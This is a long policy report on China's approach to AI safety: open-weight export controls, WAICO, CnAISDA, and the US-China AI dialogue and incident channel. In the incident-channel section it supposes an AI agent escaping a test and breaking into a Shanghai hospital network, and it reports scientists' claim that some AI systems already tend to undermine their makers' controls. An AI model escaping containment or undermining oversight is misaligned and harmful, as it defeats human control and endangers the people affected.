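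Concordia AI said in its newsletter on 29 October that the proposed export controls would not end open-weight releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week of the proposal, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. It adds that the government also cited the need to keep AI "under human control". Export controls can do little about that, because they would not apply to a model that escaped control inside China.

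The ministry has not explained at what point a general model becomes a restricted hacking tool. This is the most important gap in the draft, because an AI system that is good at programming is usually also good at finding security flaws. It is also unclear whether officials could refuse the automatic licence to an open model that crossed that point. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is just before first publication, where an automatic licence would provide almost no control. Public comment on the draft ran until 15 November, and only the duty to register certain transfers took effect immediately.

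### Has Beijing made up its mind?

Webster argues that China has not decided in favour of open weights. Many readers took Xi's call to encourage open source as such a decision, but the phrase goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, and Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not find their risks unacceptable. He expects officials to step in only when they see dangers that outweigh the benefits and that they cannot reduce in other ways.

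He doubts that dissidents will be the reason China bans open release. Running a model powerful enough to matter can require millions of dollars of hardware, and anyone who used it to reach the Chinese public would have to do so on platforms that check identities and monitor users. Cyberattacks on China are more likely to prompt a ban, although the country is already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, and a new model helps only attackers who also have the expertise and computers to use it. A demonstration that AI could help design a pathogen might alarm leaders more. Even then, they could first require developers to filter training data or make models refuse dangerous requests.

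Officials may also think they have time to respond. Silicon Valley usually estimates that the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the American ones, and Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. An engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang, saying that few people have the computing power to threaten China with these models, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models.

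This reasoning is sound only while the lag lasts, and the lag may end sooner in some skills than in others. GLM-5.3 matched leading American models at finding flaws while still behind them in other ways. Users can also improve a model after its release, so one that looked safe when officials allowed it may later become unsafe. The engineer also leaves out criminals who rent computing power and considers only threats to China.

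The October draft fits Webster's view, although he wrote two months earlier. The ministry would learn through registration who is sending what abroad, and licensing would give it a legal way to refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal similarly, as a sign that Beijing is not stopping open releases but wants people to know that it can. The draft fits just as well with a settled policy of openness that keeps the power to block releases in an emergency. The first refusal of a licence to a dangerous open model, or the first approval of one that plainly deserved refusal, would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

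### The case for openness

Defenders of open-weight models argue that a state can worry about safety without restricting them. They point out that some research on how models work is impossible without the weights. UK AISI says this is true of some of its own work, but it also warns that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's permission, which matters in China because companies there publish few safety results.

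A second argument concerns power. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, foreign users lost access and had no say in the decision. Nobody can cut off people who have their own copy of the weights. Chinese officials present open models as help for poorer countries, and in this respect they do help. But an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the more important contest is over whose models everyone else builds on. If Zhang Huibin is right that standards spread with the technology, open weights both reduce dependence on American companies and increase China's influence.

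An official who accepts these arguments can fear AI and still favour open release, so the releases are only modest evidence against Chinese concern. The arguments are stronger for some dangers than for others. In software, defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and repair flaws, though attackers may strike before the repairs are made. Axios reports that researchers had just found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Defenders mostly lose this advantage with biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in the two weeks that Zhipu spent on its extra checks.

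## What does China offer in international forums?

People abroad can download most of China's best AI models, so other governments have a stake in the safety rules Beijing will accept. Since 2023 China has proposed four international texts on AI and signed a fifth, from a summit in Britain. In several, it asks for safety tests and early warnings, but its firmest promises are to keep talking and to help developing countries.

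| Text | China's part | Main content | What it commits China to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Author | Tests based on risk levels; equal rights to develop AI | Nothing specific |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | One of 28 countries to sign, with the EU | Catastrophic risks of frontier AI; developers' responsibility for safety | Continued dialogue and a meeting in 2024 |
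| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Main sponsor | Help for developing countries | Nothing binding |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Host of the conference that issued it | 13 proposals, including shared safety tests | Nothing binding |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Proposer and host | Training, technology and industrial cooperation | Membership and a headquarters in Shanghai |

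### Four texts without obligations

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, his programme of building and lending abroad. Within a week, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. In the official text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China warns of "unpredictable risks". Global Times reports that China also wants countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk.

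Other parts of the initiative serve China's interests more directly. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes a demand for "equal rights" to develop AI, whatever a country's "size, strength or social system", and a complaint about "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. The United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China the same week.

Two weeks later China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which gives developers of unusually powerful AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The governments themselves promised only to continue the dialogue and meet again the next year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence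 safety* (2023) reports that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, offered more collaboration on an international "governance framework". China usually prefers the United Nations, but by signing it accepted a discussion of catastrophic risk in a forum that Britain had designed.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping poorer countries acquire the skills and technology to use AI, known as capacity-building. The United States supported it. The resolution is a recommendation, and it deals more with unequal access than with danger. A year later, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes China, Russia and Pakistan, welcomed the resolution in a declaration, which Geopolitechs published in English as *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

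The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 contains the most detail on safety. Its proposals include emergency response, ways to trace misuse, a system for sharing threat information, and shared platforms for safety tests, with countries recognising each other's results. If the last proposal worked, a laboratory in London could accept a result from Shanghai instead of repeating the test. But Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) points out that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that no agency had publicly taken charge of it. The 2026 conference added two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on AI ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

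### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC). On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's WAIC speech, China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more had joined by August. The membership below comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

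| Region | Founding signatories | Joined soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
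| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list did not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and population. China alone accounts for over a third of the members' combined population.

In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational. China was the first to approve the agreement. Its legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

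WAICO's official purpose is broad enough to include frontier risk. In its report on the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists international cooperation, global governance, and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC's summary of the agreement gives three more practical priorities:

- build up members' abilities through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
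- match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and cooperate on industry and open-source software;
- support the UN's work on AI and development.

WAICO's council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council can set up working groups and admit observers, so it could start a group on dangerous models and invite American or British testers as observers. SESEC's summary mentions no power to inspect laboratories, demand test results or halt a release. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, so a WAICO rule on frontier models would mostly bind Chinese developers. China has not proposed such a rule.

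WAICO could still help with more ordinary dangers. Companies and ministries in many member countries will probably run Chinese open models on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them. Local staff who know how to test those models and report accidents would make them safer to use.

### Who built CnAISDA?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has less official weight than WAICO but a closer connection to frontier risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of well-connected experts. The main figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, all at Tsinghua University, and the AI researcher Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

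When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, these experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference supported the idea. A month later the party's leaders called for AI safety oversight, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role. Some website operators claimed to represent a Chinese institute before the government had backed one. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, at an event on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the event.

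China formed CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions rather than choosing one of them. Members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A more surprising member is CCID, a centre under the industry ministry that coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name.

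CnAISDA has no regulatory powers. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. It used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website existed only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's name also suggests a foreign audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

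Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. A network could talk to foreign institutes without imposing new tests on Chinese developers. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at the economic planning agency (the NDRC), said the member institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

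CnAISDA's early proposals were more ambitious than its resources. At its Paris launch, it circulated a document proposing that countries agree on red lines and on early-warning thresholds for AI that could cause catastrophe or human extinction, and that governments be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version refers to the *distribution* (分发) of such models, which, taken literally, would include releasing open weights. Fu, however, argued in a newspaper column about the launch that open models are easier to check for problems, even if they may be easier to misuse.

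### How near are the scientists to power?

Yao has given the bluntest warnings. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction. In 2024, Yao and Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* with Western scientists, warning of "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI.

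In July 2025, Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Shanghai Consensus with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. The signatories said some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. They asked for global red lines that outsiders could verify.

Chinese experts also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2025, an evidence review led by Bengio. According to Singer and colleagues, three prominent Chinese scientists helped oversee it. Zeng sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The review helps Chinese and foreign experts argue from the same evidence, but it is not binding on governments.

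Yao, Xue and Zeng advise people in power rather than making policy themselves. Xue advises the State Council and the science ministry. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Xi wrote Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao also attended Hinton's 2025 meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. The official summary of the meeting mentions opportunities and challenges but doesn't specify which risks they discussed.

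Singer and colleagues consider these experts' concern genuine, but say CnAISDA represents a minority position within Chinese AI policy. Its founders have had more visible success with diplomacy than with domestic rules. China now has a body that can talk to foreign safety institutes, but no binding test for loss of control. Foreign scientists who meet Yao at conferences can learn a good deal about his fears, but little about whether the Politburo shares them.

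### Shared rules or influence?

Some analysts see China's diplomacy mainly as a bid for influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing is seeking developing countries' support so that they will help it set the rules for AI. A Chinese official privately told its author that China planned to expand WAICO greatly, mostly by adding developing countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) likewise describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system.

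Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, explain how influence over rules could become a commercial advantage. If a country adopted Chinese requirements for training data, content and registration, Chinese companies would already know how to meet them, while American companies would have to adapt. American companies would also face political dilemmas, because China's requirements protect the Communist Party as well as the public. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Beijing improves its reputation abroad even when its engagement is mostly for show.

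Chinese scholars present the same facts more favourably. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that Fu leads, says WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice. Many of those countries want what China is offering. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva ten days before the WAICO signing, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building. China's emphasis on training is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't care about danger, since a country that wanted broad support for safety rules might also begin with training.

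The absence of Western members is also ambiguous. It could suggest that China wants WAICO mainly for influence among developing countries, since a body for shared rules on frontier AI would need the United States. But WAICO is open to any state, and China could have wanted the United States to join even though it has not. Washington is wary of such organisations. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

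The best evidence for an interest in shared rules comes from proposals that go beyond training. The 2025 plan proposes shared tests, and several people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation. They had in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Others discussed common test suites and a shared way to classify and report accidents. Graylin expects more interest in stopping criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons than in proposals about loss of control. The conversations were private, though, and the same people doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

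Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO to rival the UN, but that its actual work complements the UN's. The way China has divided its effort supports the claim about intent. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and the public support of Xi and his foreign minister, while the proposals on red lines and shared tests came from a conference and from a network with no visible budget. So far, China has put more effort into gaining influence among developing countries than into shared rules on dangerous AI. But China could build WAICO without the United States, whereas an inspection system would have been of little use to it unless another AI power joined.

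### What would tell the two apart?

Another declaration would reveal little about China's motives, because a government would sign it whether it mainly wanted shared rules or influence. An offer to let foreign experts inspect an unreleased Chinese model would be far more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of China making such an offer was 20 per cent if it mainly wanted shared rules and 2 per cent if it mainly wanted influence. An offer would then multiply the odds that it mainly wanted shared rules by ten. The absence of an offer would reduce those odds by less than a fifth, because even a government that wanted shared rules would usually not make one, for fear of exposing military or commercial secrets.

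Sharing test results would be easier and would still reveal something. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already test models. They could send foreign institutes their full results, including the names of the models that did badly, which CAICT left out when it published its tests of coding models. Results on models that are still closed would be the most useful, because foreign testers can download and examine open ones, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. For the same reason, China would give up little by sharing its findings on an open model.

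Limits on China's own developers would be stronger evidence still. Beijing could ban companies from publishing the weights of models above a set level of biological or hacking ability, and enforce the ban against a popular model. China would then lose some of the foreign users on whom its influence depends. A voluntary promise would be much weaker evidence. For example, CAICT's 2025 update to its safety commitments for companies added a pledge to take part in "global dialogues" on safety, which any company could keep by attending conferences.

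WAICO's early work may provide the first clues about whether China wants shared rules or influence. The case that it wants shared rules will be much stronger if the council creates a group on frontier testing, gives foreign safety institutes a part in designing the tests and applies the results to Chinese models. Concentrating on matching members with Chinese suppliers and spreading Chinese content rules would instead greatly strengthen the case that it wants influence. Graylin suggests watching whether any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, asks to become an observer. Such a request would be better evidence of that country's willingness to engage than of Beijing's motives, but China's answer, and how much it let the new observer see, would help show what Beijing wants.

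## What have talks between Beijing and Washington produced?

Between 2023 and early December 2026, the two governments agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on the models its companies may build or release.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, Woodside, California | Agreement to hold government talks |
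| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | One day of talks; no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to set up a dialogue |
| About 20 September 2026 | He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, New York | First session, within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Next exchange planned for November; incident channel |
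| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | No joint text on AI; Bessent reports a pledge on military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

After President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI, officials needed six months to arrange the first meeting. Beijing was even warier of discussing nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep people in control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 an American arms control official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise, but neither did at the time.

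The delegations met in Geneva later that month. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side and brought officials from several of the agencies that regulate and fund AI. In its summary of the meeting, the American government said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese government's summary said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two governments never held a second session.

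In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these points in their summaries. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. That is possible, but the agreement may have come from other contacts, such as the August visit to Beijing by Biden's national security adviser.

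The nuclear statement required little of either side. It covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the warning systems and intelligence analysis that a leader would rely on in making it. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still contribute to a nuclear war, even if a human gave the order. Neither government was known to be planning to let AI launch weapons, and the statement has no means of verification. It is therefore weak evidence of restraint, but better evidence of willingness to negotiate, since China agreed in November to a commitment it had not offered in May.

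The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for a year and a half. Trump, who had returned to office in January 2025, met Xi in South Korea that October. China's summary of the meeting listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, along with illegal immigration and infectious disease, but no AI talks followed.

### Why talks resumed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump visited Beijing the next month. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments, but gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

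Fear of cyberattack explains the timing well, but Mythos may have changed minds in Washington more than in Beijing. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the official talks to resume, according to Concordia AI. In February the former diplomat Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a security conference in Munich. Neither spoke for the government, but their remarks show that some well-connected Chinese experts already supported talks or cooperation before Anthropic revealed Mythos.

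Mythos did appear in the Chinese argument for talks. On the first day of Trump's visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay that used the model to show how fast AI was advancing. The essay warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. It is more informative than the same words from a university would be, because the security services don't have to share the foreign ministry's enthusiasm for dialogue. But it also flatters China by presenting it as one of two indispensable powers.

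Beijing may also have felt more confident. In 2024 Chinese companies were further behind, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that American safety proposals would help keep them there. By 2026 the companies had more to offer and less reason to fear being kept behind. This explanation and the cyberattack one could both be true, and the public record is too thin to say which mattered more.

Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors is hard for China to accept, because a serious effort would restrict the open-weight releases that win Chinese companies foreign users, while most leading American models are already closed. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, described the purpose of the talks more broadly, saying he wanted a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries "check brakes before setting off".

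### Two versions of the Washington agreement

In May, Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began about four months later, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. It said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent's main interest at these meetings was a channel for reporting incidents.

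A few days later in Washington, Trump and Xi endorsed both the dialogue and the channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ in only two places. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026". The White House also called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI. The Chinese text calls the talks the "AI Dialogue" and never uses his term.

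Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI, while researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability, so the American name doesn't show that the governments agreed to discuss systems that advanced. In both texts, the subject of the talks is the risks and benefits of AI.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight results. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

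### How an incident channel could help

A channel between the two governments is most useful when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect the US government. If Washington knows what happened, it can use the channel to tell Beijing before China retaliates.

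But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be believed, Washington might have to provide records of what the agent did, which could reveal the model's abilities and the weaknesses of the company's safeguards. The channel would be most useful if the two sides agreed in advance what evidence to share, but they have not announced such an agreement.

They also haven't said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. They may struggle to agree on a definition, because the most serious category in China's emergency guidelines for generative AI includes misinformation that threatens national security. American officials would be unlikely to report political speech to Beijing. A narrower list of cyberattacks, escaped AI agents and stolen models would avoid the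 problem.

Information would also have to reach the officials who run the dialogue. Under China's guidelines, companies should report serious incidents to regulators, but a vice premier responsible for trade leads China's side of the dialogue. The Treasury leads the American side, while companies report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office under California's law. A warning could arrive too late if officials have to find out during a crisis who is allowed to pass it on.

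### Shenzhen and the missing November session

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most specific agenda either government had published.

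Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The summary attributes this to Xi alone and mentions no agreement on military AI. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

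Bessent went further the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

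The first of these versions covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the others leave smaller actions to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard that Biden and Xi set for nuclear use. An officer who approved a thousand targets in a minute would be involved but have little control over what happened. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

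Unlike in Lima, China has not publicly confirmed that it accepted the pledge. Bessent's account may still be accurate, since official summaries leave out much of what leaders discuss, and the pledge is close to what Chinese diplomats have long proposed. But a promise reported only in an American interview doesn't bind China's army. Until Beijing confirms the pledge, Bessent's account is better evidence of what Washington thinks it obtained than of what Xi accepted.

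The only known round of the new dialogue took place in New York. A second was planned for November, but it is doubtful that it happened. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next round was "set for November", without saying that it had taken place (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a session since. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November round, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

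### Which side asked for more?

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024 | Raised concerns about China's misuse of AI | Objected to American restrictions; preferred the UN |
| Lima, 2024 | Human control of nuclear use; prudence in military AI | The same |
| Beijing, 2026 | Talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue, with no stated agenda |
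| Washington, 2026 | "SI" dialogue by November; incident channel | "AI" dialogue in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Humans in military decisions; guardrails are good | Xi's call to guard against risks and keep AI under human control |

The Biden administration wanted talks about the dangers of advanced AI and a promise on nuclear weapons, and China was slow to agree to either. China asked the United States to end its technology restrictions, and Washington refused.

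In 2026 Xi has asked for broader cooperation than Trump has. At a summit in Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump was reluctant at the summit to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, he rejected global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Bessent has made more specific requests than Xi has, including an exchange of testing methods.

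Xi made his broad request to a president who opposes global rules, so China gets credit for caution with little risk that Washington will accept and ask to inspect Chinese laboratories. Because Trump refused, nobody has tested how much Xi would concede. If China declined an American president's offer of mutual limits on dangerous models, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it wants cooperation. The talks so far support only the narrower conclusion that Beijing wants regular contact with Washington on AI and will accept measures that reduce misunderstandings.

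Both sides also use the talks for other purposes. Three days after the Washington summit ended, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Bessent argued in his interview about the military pledge that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. A consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips, and could help to build trust.

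### What Chinese experts proposed

Around the May summit, Chinese experts published more detailed plans than their government did. Concordia AI collected several of these plans and cautions that they are not official policy.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies centre CISS, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She proposed four smaller steps: technical exchanges on evaluating models, rehearsals for AI emergencies, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. One of her reasons was that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. By November the governments had promised an incident channel, and Bessent expected exchanges on testing. This overlap shows that a prominent Chinese expert considered such steps acceptable before Washington announced them, but not that she influenced either side.

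Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join the Lima nuclear statement, and China and the United States to work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. He regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use in those systems. That would address the statement's main weakness, which is that it doesn't cover the AI systems that inform a leader's decision.

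The Shenzhen summit offered a chance to include Russia in the talks. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met there on the same day and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts as the other subjects, but not AI. Reuters reports that China still rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller.

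Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more concerned with the terms of cooperation. She supported exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating and red-teaming models, and wanted the talks to concentrate on high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control. But she said China would not accept a role in "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", and she warned against using safety to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Talks could fail over these conditions if American officials regard limits on the most dangerous open models as basic safety and Chinese officials see them as an attack on China's industry.

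Cai also thinks that rules for AI must include developing countries. An agreement between the two leading powers would be quicker to negotiate, but would conflict with China's claim to speak for countries excluded from such agreements. CICIR argues that only Beijing and Washington can lead, so influential Chinese experts may not all see this conflict the same way.

Abiri, writing after Shenzhen, argued that an incident channel helps only once something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he thinks a belief that has become American policy is an obstacle to this. China would face difficulties too. Its negotiators would have to ask for a testing standard on loss of control that their own government has yet to adopt.

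### China's record on military AI

The reported Shenzhen pledge resembles positions that China has taken since at least 2021, when it submitted a paper on military AI to a UN meeting on conventional weapons. China asked countries to use the technology prudently and keep weapons under human control. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 takes broadly the same position, but both documents leave China to decide what human control requires.

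China was more precise in a 2022 paper for the same UN talks, and its precision narrowed the commitment. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in their operation;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn and change in ways that exceed human expectations.

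If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover very few. A drone that chose its own human targets would be exempt as long as an operator could call it back. China's army could therefore develop most of the autonomous weapons it might want. The army's doctrine is that future wars will be "intelligentised", with AI used throughout its weapons and command systems.

China has a mixed record at the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present accepted a set of principles, but China and the United States did not.

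None of these texts was binding, so supporting one committed a country to little, and a refusal is more informative. China became less willing to join as the texts became more detailed. But it refused in Seoul only two months before it accepted the nuclear statement in Lima. It may have done so because it prefers to make military promises directly to Washington, where it can negotiate the wording and count on a matching promise. The United States also refused, in 2026, so it is hard to treat China's refusal as a sign of unusual ambition.

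### Objections to the talks

Some Americans doubt that these talks are worth having. Melanie Hart, a former State Department adviser on China, argues that Beijing has used past talks to gather information. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under Biden, doubts Beijing's good faith.

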